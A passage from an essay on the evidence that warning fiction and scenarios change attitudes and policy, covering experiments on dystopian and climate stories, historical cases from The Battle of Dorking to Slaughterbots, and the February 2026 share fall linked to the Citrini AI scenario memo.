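A story about powerful people endangering everyone else might also make readers more willing to excuse violence against the powerful. Jones and Paris (2018), in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, tested this with existing fiction, although none of it warned about AI. In three experiments, participants read an extract from a dystopian novel and watched scenes from the film version. All three used *The Hunger Games*, in which downtrodden people rebel against a cruel elite, and the first also used *Divergent*.

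Participants then rated, from 0 (never) to 100 (always), how far certain actions are justified if people perceive a government as unjust. The table combines the three experiments and compares people who saw *The Hunger Games* with people who saw nothing, 550 in all. Jones and Paris calculated the differences before rounding.

| Action | After *The Hunger Games* | No story | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
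| Civil disobedience | 73 | 74 | −1 (could be chance) |
| Property damage | 34 | 28 | +6 |
| Cyberattacks | 34 | 30 | +5 |
| Violent protest | 27 | 21 | +6 |
| Armed rebellion | 27 | 20 | +7 |

The story made people more accepting of damage and violence but did not change their view of peaceful disobedience. Even so, the average rating for armed rebellion stayed much closer to "never" than to "always".

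Jones and Paris also tested whether violent images alone would have the same effect. In the second experiment, a group watched violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films, which have no dystopian politics, and showed no significant increase compared with people who saw nothing. In the third, a group read and watched real news about Thai protesters facing tear gas and water cannons. Dystopian fiction increased acceptance of violence more than the news did, by about six or seven points on the two violent actions.

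The evidence is weaker than the combined figures suggest. In the third experiment, ratings of both violent actions were five points higher with *The Hunger Games* than with no story, but neither difference was statistically significant. Jones and Paris used one-tailed tests throughout, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction and so make it easier to find one. Most of the participants were students. Saying that rebellion could be justified is also very different from planning one. Jones and Paris wrote on Good Authority that dystopian fiction alone is highly unlikely to send people into the streets to break things, since political violence also depends on grievances, resources and opportunity.

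If Jones and Paris's explanation is right, a story's plot matters more than how dark it is. The stories they tested have unjust rulers and heroes who fight back. In *AI 2027*, a committee of executives and officials makes the decisive choice, so readers have no rebel to follow. A scenario in which the public rises against secretive AI companies would be much closer to the stories in the experiments.

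### Fear, efficacy and fatalism

A frightening warning can fail if it leaves people with nothing to do. People who think a danger is serious have a reason to act if they also believe they can do something to reduce it, a belief called efficacy. Without it, they can still reduce their fear by avoiding the subject, doubting the warning or deciding that the outcome is already settled. For a risk such as AI, which hardly anyone can reduce alone, efficacy depends largely on whether people think governments listen to them.

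Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns about extinction have not mobilised people for long. They name several psychological barriers: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can find nothing in their own lives to connect with the end of humanity. AIM tries to provide that connection. Trippenbach and colleagues report that concern about AI rises when messages deal with nearer harms to jobs, relationships and mental health, a claim they also checked by testing messages on 1,063 people. But concern alone would not overcome fatalism, since a person can be very worried about losing a job to AI and still see no way to prevent it.

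The best evidence that fiction can build efficacy comes from climate policy. *The narrative of policy change* (Page, Ruebeck and Walsh, 2023) reports an experiment with about 6,000 Americans who accepted that humans cause climate change. At the start, only 18 percent agreed even somewhat that the US government responds when groups of citizens push for policy on issues like climate change. Two-thirds watched a factual video about the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history. Half of these then watched a five-minute animated story, openly presented as fiction, which the researchers had written and produced for about $11,000.

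In the story, a young woman called Annie loses her dog to a heatwave and feels angry and hopeless. An old man organising a climate march persuades her that citizens can force change. She recruits others, thousands march, her interview is on the news across the country, and a climate bill passes.

Belief that government responds to citizens rose by only 0.07 standard deviations with the factual video, and by a further 0.51 with the story. Participants also had a chance of winning $80 and could promise part of it to groups that lobby for climate policy. The story increased the average promise by $2.88, or 19 percent. It also raised the share of people who clicked on a link to a map of climate marches by about four percentage points from a base of roughly 8 percent, a relative increase of 54 percent.

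Page and colleagues took more care than most to rule out answers meant to please the researchers. One to four days later, they invited the same people to a survey on political activity under a different researcher's name, and none indicated that they had noticed the connection. Those who had seen the story still rated citizen action as 0.2 SD more effective and gave 16 percent more to climate lobbying. The questions were different this time, so the smaller figure for efficacy doesn't show how quickly the effect faded.

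Viewers of the story felt sadder and angrier than those who saw only the factual video, but also more hopeful, more motivated and less anxious. The factual video, which reported good news, made people happier and calmer, and slightly reduced their desire for the government to do more. Much of the story's effect on action disappeared when the researchers adjusted for efficacy and feelings of motivation. This suggests that both contributed, but the researchers did not vary either one separately.

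The experiment also had no group that saw Annie's dog die but didn't see a march afterward. It shows that a sad story with a remedy can move people to act, but not whether the same story without one would have made them give up. Jones and Paris looked for fatalism after dystopian fiction and found no significant loss of political trust or efficacy. But *The Hunger Games* is about people who fight back, and students in their focus groups said such stories made them feel that ordinary people could challenge the system. Neither study tested an ending like the "race" branch of *AI 2027*, in which AIs kill nearly everyone and no reader could have done anything about it. These experiments therefore don't establish that such endings cause fatalism, though the idea is reasonable.

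*Europe 2031* ends with recommendations, but the first is massive investment in computing power, which only governments and large companies can carry out. An ordinary reader might finish the scenario knowing what should happen and still feel powerless.

Stories can also give people more confidence in political action than the facts support. Page and colleagues' viewers thought better of marches after watching a fictional one succeed, although this is not evidence that real marches work. They also rated contacting politicians as more effective. That belief has some support, because Page and colleagues cite experiments in which messages from citizens shifted the votes of legislators below the national level. The story increased interest in marches, the one form of protest that Annie had tried, but had no detectable effect on whether people took steps to email Congress.

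## What earlier warning fiction changed

Nobody ran an experiment in which some people saw the famous warnings of the past and others didn't, so historians have to judge what would have happened without them. But these warnings reached millions of people, including some who could act on them.

A work of warning fiction can draw attention to a danger, change people's attitudes to it, lead an official to make a decision, or help bring about a law. Evidence of one of these effects is poor evidence of another. For example, a film can be in the news for weeks without changing public opinion, and a president can order an inquiry because of a film that nobody else at the meeting has seen.

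### The Battle of Dorking

In May 1871, a few months after German armies defeated France, *Blackwood's Magazine* published an anonymous story called *The Battle of Dorking*. In it, an old man tells his grandchildren how Germany conquered Britain fifty years earlier. The invaders cripple the fleet, land in Sussex, break through the British line at Dorking in Surrey and march on London. Britain loses its empire and has to pay taxes to Germany. George Chesney, an army engineer, wrote the story and openly called it propaganda for better defences.

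Kirkwood (2012), in *The Impact of Fiction on Public Debate in Late Victorian Britain*, reports that *The Battle of Dorking* sold more than 80,000 copies as a sixpenny booklet in June 1871 and another 30,000 in July. By the end of the year it had been translated into six languages. The prime minister, William Gladstone, attacked the story in a speech at Whitby, complaining that such writing made Britain look ridiculous abroad and led to "the spending of more and more of your money".

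Members of Parliament were still citing Chesney's story years later. In 1877 Lord Charles Beresford, a naval officer, recalled how its invaders had disabled the fleet with torpedoes. He treated the story as a scenario rather than a forecast, calling such an attack "not very probable" but "at all events possible".

The story also led people to check facts as they argued. In January 1872 the Liberal politician William Vernon Harcourt wrote to *The Times* that an invasion was impossible, and added a few weeks later that he was much more afraid of being run over by a cab. In a lecture that May, he said that the British army had needed 400 ships to reach the Crimea in 1854, and the French 280. An army engineer consulted the official report on that war and replied that the true number was less than a quarter of what Harcourt had claimed, which made an invasion look easier. Harcourt later adopted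 his critics' figures.

No one polled the public in 1871, so the story's effect on attitudes is harder to judge. Philip Muntz, another Liberal, told Parliament that there had been a panic that year and that a government official had blamed it on publications like Chesney's. But the public had also just seen Prussia and its allies defeat one of the strongest armies in Europe.

The evidence that the story influenced an official decision is weaker still. In September 1871 the army held manoeuvres with almost 33,000 men on the hills around Dorking, and Kirkwood attributes them to the story. The date and place are consistent with this, but also with a response to the Franco-Prussian War. The attacking side practised Prussian tactics, and an army marching on London from the Sussex coast would have to cross those hills anyway. To settle the matter, a historian would need a letter or minute showing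 that whoever ordered the manoeuvres had the story in mind.

Britain had completed thirteen forts along the same hills by 1903, and three of them overlook the fictional battlefield. Kirkwood finds the resemblance striking but is more cautious about this link, writing that "one cannot draw a direct line of causation" from the story to the forts.

### The Day After

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about ordinary people in Kansas and Missouri before and after a nuclear war. Overpeck (2012), in *Remember! It's Only a Movie!*, puts the audience at about 100 million, while other researchers say over 80 million. Controversy beforehand helped make the audience tens of millions larger than expected. Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons organised viewing parties, conservatives accused ABC of undermining the country's defences, and psychiatrists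 warned people not to watch alone.

The film now has a reputation for helping to change the course of the Cold War. Craig (2023) argues in *The Day After* that the events of that autumn, including President Ronald Reagan's viewing of the film, led to "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy". Craig also wrote a book subtitled "How 'The Day After' Helped End the Cold War", which KTVZ, an Oregon broadcaster, cited in a feature on the film's influence.

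Reagan saw the film at Camp David on 10 October and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". People often quote that remark, but they less often quote a line soon after it in the same *Diary Entry* (1983), where he described his reaction as "one of our having to do all we can to have a deterrent", which was already his policy. On 18 November, two days before the broadcast, he called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and wrote that "we're going to take it over" and present it as a reason to continue as before.

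Reagan's staff had been preparing for the broadcast of *The Day After*. In a memo of 3 November, Kevin Hopkins (1983) told the presidential adviser Edwin Meese that the film could significantly affect public opinion, and recommended a plan to limit the damage or turn the film to the administration's advantage. Right after the broadcast, Secretary of State George Shultz said on ABC that the film showed why nuclear war was unacceptable, and that preventing it had been American policy for decades.

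Reagan did become more conciliatory towards the Soviet Union, but he had reasons besides the film. On the day he called it propaganda, he also had what he described as a "most sobering" briefing on the plan for responding to a nuclear attack. He wrote that the Soviets were so afraid of an attack that someone ought to tell them no one intended one. Earlier that month, a NATO exercise had come close to convincing the Soviet military that a real attack was beginning. Wittner points out in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that Reagan had been saying publicly since April 1982 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

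Overpeck found that the film had no immediately noticeable effect on Reagan's foreign policy. Reagan went ahead with new missiles in Europe. According to Overpeck's summary of Reagan's memoirs, the film persuaded him that a nuclear war could not be won, and he later ordered faster work on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against missiles, after learning that some military officers thought such a war could be won. If the film contributed to that order, it helped a weapons programme, which the freeze campaigners did not want. Reagan's diary strongly suggests that the film upset him, but it is weak evidence that the film changed what he did.

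The public's reaction is better documented. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random samples of Americans before and after the film on the evening it was broadcast. They found that the film did not transform people's views of armaments or nuclear war. The one surprising change was that people rallied to Reagan. A George Washington University poll also found that support for a nuclear freeze was the same after the film as before.

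That support had little room to grow, since polls in 1982 had put it as high as eight in ten. People questioned within hours of the film may have been reacting to Shultz as well as to the film itself.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found much larger effects because they asked about different things. They surveyed people two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, respondents thought about nuclear war more, believed they were less likely to survive one, had less desire to survive one, and felt less able to help prevent one. Even so, more of them intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had seen the film.

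That combination fits poorly with the idea that people who feel powerless will give up. But stating an intention is easier than acting on it. Crossen and colleagues also looked at contacts with Congress, the White House and antinuclear groups, and found no new antinuclear movement.

Schofield and Pavelchak found many of the same changes among people who had not watched the film. They attribute these to the publicity, which is plausible, since the film was hard to avoid hearing about. The news is another possible cause. American missiles began arriving in West Germany within days of the broadcast, and Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks. Longer trends also complicate the comparison. Powell, in a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, uses survey data to show that the sense that nuclear war was imminent had peaked in 1982 and was already falling when the film came out.

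Overpeck describes two families whom a television news programme interviewed about the film. Both took it as an argument against nuclear deterrence. The family that already supported disarmament thought it would wake people up, and the family that supported deterrence called it propaganda. Neither could name a part of the film that supported or challenged their position.

Conservative fiction was no more effective. In 1987 ABC broadcast *Amerika*, a miniseries about the United States under Soviet domination, enforced by United Nations troops. William Adams, who had also worked on the *Day After* surveys, again questioned people before and after the broadcast. According to EPPC (1987), a conservative think tank, the figure for opinion of the United Nations was 49 percent before the series and 50 percent after.

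### WarGames and the president's question

In *WarGames*, which opened in June 1983, a teenager looking for new computer games dials into an American military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls the film one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy in Washington.

In the usual version of the story, from the journalist Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, Reagan watched the film at Camp David and could not stop thinking about it. A few days later, at a White House meeting about missiles and arms talks, he described the plot at length to members of Congress and senior officials, none of whom had seen the film. He then asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, whether something like it could really happen. The Reagan Library's list of films he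 watched confirms the viewing but not the conversation. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, gives a different account of the later part of the story in its internal history, *American Cryptology Book IV*.

| Event | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reagan watches *WarGames* | 4 June 1983 | The Reagan Library's list |
| Reagan asks Vessey whether it could happen | 8 June 1983 | Kaplan's account |
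| Vessey replies that "the problem is much worse than you think" | A week later | Kaplan's account |
| Reagan signs NSDD-145, a directive on computer security | 17 September 1984 | Well documented, but Kaplan and the NSA differ on its causes |
| Congress limits the NSA's role to national security systems | 1987 | The Computer Security Act |

Kaplan says that Reagan's question set off a series of memos, studies and working groups that ended in the directive. The NSA's history lists other causes, including Soviet interception of American communications, poor security at the embassy in Moscow, the exposure of John Walker's spy ring, and worry about break-ins to American computers. It adds that a group of National Security Council staff pushed hard for the NSA to be involved. It doesn't mention *WarGames* among the causes.

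That list is not entirely reliable either. The FBI arrested Walker in May 1985, eight months after Reagan signed the directive, so the exposure of his ring can't have led to it. An official history may also leave out a film because mentioning it would make the policy look frivolous. But officials had been worried about computer security long before 1983. In 1972, testers hired to check the Defense Intelligence Agency's databases took control of the system from a remote terminal, and the Defense Department set up a computer security centre in January 1981.

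Kaplan calls the question "very old" and explains that Vessey could answer within a week because he took it to an assistant secretary of defense who had once worked at the NSA. The film most likely affected the timing of the new policy. It prompted the president to ask a question his officials could already answer, which helped people who already wanted the change.

Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, warned in a 1967 paper that anyone with the right skills could break into a shared computer network. The paper failed to persuade the builders of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, to add security. Ware later advised the film's writers, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes. When they wondered whether a military computer would really be open to public phone lines, he told them that some officers left a connection open so that they could work from home at weekends.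 The film brought Ware's point to the president's attention in 1983.

The policy that followed was questionable. The film is about a badly protected military computer, but the directive also gave the NSA, a secretive military intelligence agency, influence over the computers of civilian agencies. Kaplan writes that the directive put the NSA in charge of securing every server and network in the United States. The agency's history describes a narrower authority over government communications related to national security, and an advisory role in the private sector. Many in Congress would not accept even these narrower powers.

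GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (June 1985), testimony from Congress's auditors, called the directive a positive step towards protecting sensitive information. But in 1987 Congress gave responsibility for unclassified civilian systems to the National Bureau of Standards, now called NIST, and limited the NSA to giving technical advice on them. EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987* says that Congress was right to keep a military intelligence agency from controlling unclassified information. The president signed a revised directive in July 1990, according to a letter from the National Security Council (1992).

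*WarGames* drew attention to a real weakness, and the government responded with a directive that Congress partly reversed just over three years later. The film's makers had not asked for the directive, and a story about a break-in can't show which agency should prevent the next one. Anyone who credits the film with the directive should also give it some of the blame for the directive's faults.

The film is more clearly connected to a different law. In a 1984 report on the first federal computer crime statute, a House committee cited *WarGames* as a realistic picture of how a home computer could dial into other machines. The report is primary evidence that legislators had the film in mind, but it doesn't show that they needed the film to act. Members of Congress had been introducing computer crime bills since 1977.

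### The Day After Tomorrow

*The Day After Tomorrow*, released in May 2004, warned of abrupt climate change. In the film, global warming disrupts an Atlantic current, and within days storms bury much of the northern hemisphere in ice. Scientists thought the current could weaken, but not that this could freeze New York within a week.

Anthony Leiserowitz, who studies public opinion on climate change, surveyed Americans a few weeks after the release of *The Day After Tomorrow*. People who had seen the film were more worried about global warming than those who had not, and more willing to do something about it. Some of that difference may have existed before they saw the film, though Leiserowitz used statistical adjustments to allow for this. Only about one adult in ten had seen it, and Leiserowitz found no sign that it had shifted national opinion.

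In Britain, Thomas Lowe and colleagues questioned cinema audiences before and after the film, and published the results in *Does Tomorrow Ever Come?* (2006). Viewers came out more concerned about climate change and other environmental risks, but thought it less likely that climate change would cause extreme events. They found it hard to tell the science from the drama. Many wanted to act but did not know what to do.

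The British result shows why a single question about "concern" can mislead. The film made people care more about climate change but find its most dramatic consequences less believable, perhaps because they now associated those consequences with Hollywood. Whether the film looked like a success would have depended on whether someone measured worry or belief in extreme weather.

### Slaughterbots and the campaign against autonomous weapons

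*Slaughterbots* (2017) is a short film about autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, made it with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It opens with a company executive on stage, demonstrating a palm-sized drone that recognises faces and carries just enough explosive to kill one person. Unknown attackers then send swarms of these drones to attack politicians and students, in scenes that imitate television news. At the end, Russell tells the camera that the film shows what could result from combining technologies that already exist.

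Campaigners showed the film in Geneva in November 2017, during United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, and it soon had millions of views online. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst who had worked on the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, wrote a detailed rebuttal. He argued that governments were unlikely to mass-produce such drones for use against civilians and that people could defend themselves against them. Russell and several colleagues published a reply. As with the letters to *The Times* in 1872, the story was specific enough for experts to dispute its claims.

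A decision or law that the film caused is much harder to find. The Pentagon issued its directive on autonomy in weapons in 2012, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots started in 2013, both before the film. In December 2024, seven years after the film, the UN General Assembly voted by a large majority for more talks, not for a treaty. The film may have helped keep attention on the subject in the meantime, but so did wars in which armies used drones on a scale few had expected in 2017.

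Charli Carpenter (2016) interviewed leading campaigners and observed their events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*. She found that fiction about killer robots had influenced them less than commentators often assume when they credit it with inspiring the campaign. This fits a later survey she ran with Kevin Young, in which the phrase "killer robots" made no significant difference to Americans' views overall.

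Campaigners had a reason to play down fiction's influence on them, because their opponents accused them of confusing films with reality. People are also poor judges of what has influenced them, as the experiment on irrelevant stories about companies showed. Carpenter could partly check what people told her against what she observed at events, but she couldn't tell from watching a meeting where someone's fears had come from years before.

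Campaigners can also use fiction without having been inspired by it. In 2014 Mary Wareham, who coordinated the campaign, published articles called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". A campaigner who became worried for legal or humanitarian reasons may still mention a film because journalists will recognise it. Carpenter did her research before *Slaughterbots*, so it can't show what happened after campaigners had a film of their own.

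### Judging a warning that may have worked

If people heed a warning and prevent the disaster, the warning can look like a false alarm to later audiences, who see the burden of the precautions but no sign of the danger.

A simple calculation shows how little the absence of a disaster proves in such a case. Suppose that a danger is as likely to be real as imaginary. If it is real, it leads to disaster 80 percent of the time when nobody acts, and 10 percent of the time when people take precautions. If it is imaginary, there is never a disaster. Years go by and nothing happens. The chance that the danger was real is then:

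- if nobody acted, (0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5), or about 17 percent
- if people took precautions, (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5), or about 47 percent

When a predicted disaster hasn't happened, that is good evidence the warning was mistaken if people ignored it, but hardly any evidence if they heeded it.

Defenders of a bad warning can always say that an imaginary disaster would have happened without the precautions. Germany did not invade Britain in the decades after Chesney's *The Battle of Dorking*, but Britain's navy and Germany's other priorities explain this better than the forts on the North Downs. The forts did not exist for most of that time, and the army gave up the scheme within a few years of completing it.

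The calculation also works only if the warning was a prediction. *The Day After* showed what a nuclear war would be like but did not predict one, so forty years without nuclear war do not prove that the film was wrong or that it prevented a war.

*WarGames* is easier to judge because its central claim, that an outsider could get into a sensitive government computer, was about the present, and testers had already done it in 1972. The government did not act on the warning for long. Real break-ins followed in the 1990s and, according to Kaplan, shocked senior officials who had forgotten the directive or never heard of it.

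A warning can also continue to seem relevant because nobody has dealt with the problem. In September 1914, a month after Britain went to war with Germany, G. H. Powell wrote a preface for a new edition of Chesney's *The Battle of Dorking* (1914). He wrote that warnings to one generation "must prove very ineffective if they are equally applicable to the ...", and he thought that most readers would recognise their own situation in the story. But Chesney had described an invasion of Britain, and the war was fought mainly in France and Belgium. Readers could take the war as proof that Chesney had been right about Germany, even though the events in his story had not happened.

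AI scenarios will raise the same problem. If governments slow AI development partly because of *AI 2027*, its later chapters won't come true, and critics may cite them as failed predictions. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues made their latest forecast for 2027 easier to judge by limiting it to a world without a deliberate slowdown. The forecast will have been wrong if AI falls short of it without such a slowdown, but a slowdown would leave it untested.

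## When investors and governments act on a scenario they know is invented

The warning stories of the last century took weeks or years to reach people who could act on them. Citrini Research published its memo on Sunday, 22 February 2026, and American shares fell the next day. Many investors who sold that Monday knew that nothing in the memo had happened.

### The market fall of 23 February

Citrini had more than 119,000 subscribers, according to the Taipei Times (2026), but the memo spread far beyond them. Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, shared it on X with the comment "And you think I'm bearish". Linas, in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, put its readership on X at 16 million, though such figures usually count views, which can include people who only glanced at the title.

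Before trading began on Monday, Edwards (2026) reported in *Stocks sell off as traders wake up* that S&P 500 futures were down 0.22 percent and blamed tariffs. The index opened roughly flat and briefly rose. Sosnick (2026) described in *Mr. Market’s Malign Mood* how fears about AI then hit software companies and spread to financial ones. By the close, the S&P 500 had lost 1.04 percent, the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies 1.66 percent and the Nasdaq 1.13 percent, according to *Feb 23 2026*, a market report on the blog juliachencoding (2026).

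Some individual shares fell much further. The figures below come from the Taipei Times, Linas, Trading Economics (*Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil*, 2026) and Edwards (*With his tariff plan in tatters*, 2026).

| Share or fund | Fall | Place in the memo |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 13.15% | None |
| KKR, an investment firm | 9% | Its business includes private credit, a weak point in the story |
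| American Express | 7.2% | Named as a loser |
| DoorDash | 6.6% | Named as a loser |
| Mastercard | 5.8% | Named as a loser |
| A fund of software shares | 4.8% | Software companies lose pricing power |
| Visa | 4.5% | Named as a loser |

Sources disagree on some of these figures. DePorre (2026), writing half an hour after the market closed in *'Global Intelligence Crisis' Takes the Market Down*, reported that DoorDash and American Express each fell more than 8 percent.

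Investors had other bad news to react to. The previous Friday, the Supreme Court had struck down President Trump's global tariffs. Trump replaced them with a 10 percent tariff under a different law and then raised it to 15 percent, as Barchart's *Stocks finish sharply lower on trade uncertainty and AI disruption fears* recounts. The White House gave conflicting statements about which rate applied. On Monday, Anthropic announced that its Claude Code tool could help modernise programs faster when they are written in COBOL, an old computer language that still brings IBM a lot of profitable work. IBM was the day's biggest loser in the Dow, and heise online's *Nervous stock markets* points out that the memo doesn't mention the company.

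Reporters weighed these causes differently. DePorre called the memo the primary reason for the selling. Barchart put trade policy first. So did the Associated Press story in 2 News' *Financial Markets Wall Street* (2026), which then turned to general worries about AI. The Financial Times, which Edwards quotes, wrote that markets are now at a point where blog posts move shares, "or at least where people think that they do".

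The timing doesn't show how much the memo and the tariff news each contributed to the fall, because traders could have read both before the market opened. The pattern of losses is more informative. DePorre noted that retailers and Apple held up well. They sell many imported goods, so a fall driven mainly by tariffs should have hurt them, whereas payment and software companies import little. Semafor's *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026) likewise found the losses concentrated in the sectors that the scenario describes.

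That is good evidence that fear of AI drove much of the selling, but the memo was only one source of that fear. Software shares had already been falling for weeks. James van Geelen, who founded Citrini, said he wrote the memo in response, looking for a single story that would connect the falls. The memo then deepened the slump. Its effect is clearest for companies such as DoorDash and American Express, which it named and which had no comparable news of their own in these reports. Nobody can reliably say how much of the 1.04 percent the memo caused.

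### The dispute over the economics

On Tuesday Citadel Securities published a reply by Frank Flight, *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Flight, 2026). Flight parodied the memo's first line with a real figure, an unemployment rate that had "just printed 4.28%". He also pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11 percent from a year earlier, and that a regular survey showed no jump in the share of adults who used AI at work every day.

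Flight mainly argued that AI can improve quickly without companies adopting it as quickly. New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as the remaining users have less to gain. Replacing office workers would also take far more computing power than companies now use. Rising demand would raise the price of computing, and companies would keep workers for any task where AI cost more than they did.

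Flight also appealed to the way economists add up national output:

output = consumption + investment + government spending + net exports

The memo imagines "Ghost GDP", output that benefits the owners of computing power but never circulates among ordinary consumers. Flight replied that output can't surge while total spending collapses. In national accounts, output equals total spending, so if output rises, at least one category of spending has to rise too. A White House economist made a similar complaint, that the memo "violates some of the basic accounting in economics", according to PYMNTS's *White House Economist Rejects AI Doomsday Fears*.

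The accounting argument works against a boom in output that nobody buys, but it doesn't rule out a slump, because the equation also holds when output and spending fall together. Flight accepted that AI could cause a lasting slump, but only if adoption sped up, machines replaced nearly all labour, governments did nothing, investment failed to make up the shortfall and computing power grew without limit. The job figures are weaker evidence. In the memo the stock market booms until October 2026, so a healthy economy in February fits the memo's story as well as Flight's reply.

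In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman separated the question of whether the scenario made sense from the question of why investors reacted to it, which much of the coverage had confused. He thought AI might well wipe out some industries quickly, as streaming wiped out video rental shops, but he could think of no case in which a new technology had caused an economic crisis by disrupting industries. People who lose work spend less, while lower prices leave everyone else with more to spend. He allowed one exception, which was if the losers had so much debt that they had to cut their spending by more than the winners raised theirs, but he saw no evidence for that.

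Debt is central to the memo. In the plot, as Lichtenberg (2026) summarised it in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, well-paid workers lose their salaries and default on their share of $13 trillion in home loans, while software companies default on loans from private lenders. So Krugman and Citrini agree on the sort of mechanism a crash would need, but disagree about whether American borrowers and lenders are fragile enough for it to work. Economists could investigate that question without settling how good AI will become.

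Krugman wrote that the memo contained no new facts and "may have played a role" in the fall. He thought investors were already on edge about tariffs and a possible attack on Iran, and compared them to the Americans frightened by a radio play about Martians in 1938.

Van Geelen answered his critics on the Bloomberg podcast *Odd Lots* on 27 February. According to StationLM's transcript, *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026), he praised Flight's distinction between improvement and adoption. But he argued that AI can spread without anyone deciding to adopt it, because software companies can add it to programs people already use, as they once did with spellcheck. He also said that the growing number of job advertisements included some for AI engineers, whose work might replace other people's.

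Van Geelen put the chance of the scenario at "maybe 10, 15 percent" and said his own expectations were probably closer to his critics' than to the memo's. His complaint that people ignore a disclaimer even in bold capitals is fair, but even careful readers would have found no odds in the memo's preface. He said he would not have named individual companies if he had known the memo would get 30 million views. Fahrutdinov's *"Alchemist" who earned 200%* reports that he had also told Bloomberg he would not have made it free.

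The authors' investments are another reason to read the memo with care. Co-author Alap Shah runs investments at Lotus Technology Management. According to Invezz's *Citrini report co-author urges AI tax after report sparks sell-off* (2026), his firm held short positions, which gain when a share falls, in some of the companies the memo cites. Shah told Bloomberg TV that the reaction was larger than he had expected. Fahrutdinov reports that Citrini itself had no short positions in ServiceNow, DoorDash or American Express, and that its portfolio was full of companies likely to gain from AI. Shah may have been sincere, since an investor who expects AI to hurt a company has good reason to bet against it, but his firm could profit from readers' fear whether or not the scenario was sound.

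One step in the memo's story, in which investors reward companies for replacing people, soon got some support. On Thursday Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, announced that it would cut about 40 percent of its staff, and said AI tools had changed how to run a company. *The week the AI scare turned real* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Block's shares rose nearly 14 percent the next day. Van Geelen himself wondered whether the real reason for the cuts was that Block had hired too many people during the pandemic. Whatever the reason, one company's cuts are not evidence for the memo's later steps, in which lost salaries lead to bad loans and a crash.

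### Selling without believing the story

The selling was not necessarily irrational, even though the memo contained no new facts, as Krugman remarked. An investor can learn from a story without facts if it describes a danger that the investor had overlooked. Van Geelen said he wrote the memo to describe such a danger, because he feels least comfortable when he can't see how an investment might go wrong.

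A small change of mind is enough to move a price. In the memo, shares fall 38 percent. Suppose a reader had never considered such a crash, now gives it a 2 percent chance, and changes no other expectation. The reader should value shares lower by

0.02 × 38% = 0.76%

or about 0.8 percent. The S&P 500 fell 1.04 percent. If every investor had made the same adjustment, it would account for almost three-quarters of the day's fall, although each of them still thought it 98 percent likely that the crash would not happen. A chance of 2.7 percent would account for all of it.

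The example overstates how much of the market's fall the memo could justify, because the 38 percent drop is measured from an imagined peak of about 8,000 points in late 2026, as Newsquawk's *US Market Wrap* (2026) explains. That drop would leave the index at 4,960, only 28 percent below its real level on the Friday before the memo came out. For a reader who otherwise expects shares to stay where they are, a 2 percent chance of that loss justifies marking them down by just under 0.6 percent. The chance would have to be 3.7 percent to explain all of the market's actual fall.

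Van Geelen's own odds imply a much bigger drop. An investor who raised the scenario's probability from zero to 10 percent should have marked shares down by 2.8 percent assuming the smaller loss, or 3.8 percent assuming the larger. Investors may have thought the scenario less likely than Van Geelen did, or may already have allowed for part of it.

This explanation works less well for the companies that fell furthest. A 2 percent chance of disaster can't justify marking a company down by more than 2 percent, even if the disaster would make it worthless, but DoorDash fell 6.6 percent. Some investors may have concluded that AI would shrink DoorDash's profits without a general crash, which is a different and more likely event than the one in the memo. Others may have sold for reasons unrelated to the company's future.

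Investors who knew the memo was invented may have sold because they expected other people to sell. Suppose a trader considers the memo worthless but sees an even chance that frightened investors will push a share down 4 percent by the evening, and otherwise expects no change. Waiting costs the trader 2 percent on average. If selling now and buying back later costs less than that, the trader should sell, and the sale adds to the fall the trader feared. Claudio Irigoyen, an economist at Bank of America whom Lichtenberg quotes, compared the episode to a bank run that starts from unfounded rumours. A depositor who knows the bank is sound still has a reason to withdraw money before others empty it. Ji (2026), in *Why did AI ‘science fiction’ spur market panic?*, described investors in the same position, who "tried to front-run the exit".

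A fiction label does not help when traders sell because they fear that others will. These traders already know the events are invented. Even a note that the author thought the crash very unlikely would calm them only if other traders had read it too.

The two motives should affect prices differently. If investors had discovered a neglected risk, prices should have stayed lower until new evidence came in. If they were only trying to sell before one another, prices should have recovered once the rush was over. On Tuesday morning futures on the S&P 500 were up 0.16 percent, a small part of the loss, but one morning in the middle of a tariff dispute isn't enough to show which motive drove the selling. Some sellers probably had both motives, and some had misread the memo.

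A prediction market soon offered bets on "the Citrini scenario", and on 27 February the price implied a probability of 11.6 percent. This doesn't independently support van Geelen's estimate, because the bet was on different events. According to the rules read out by the podcast's hosts, it paid out if any three of five things happened, including unemployment above 10 percent, a fall of more than 30 percent in the S&P 500 and a drop in house prices. Joe Weisenthal, one of the hosts, objected that most of this describes an ordinary financial crash, with or without AI.

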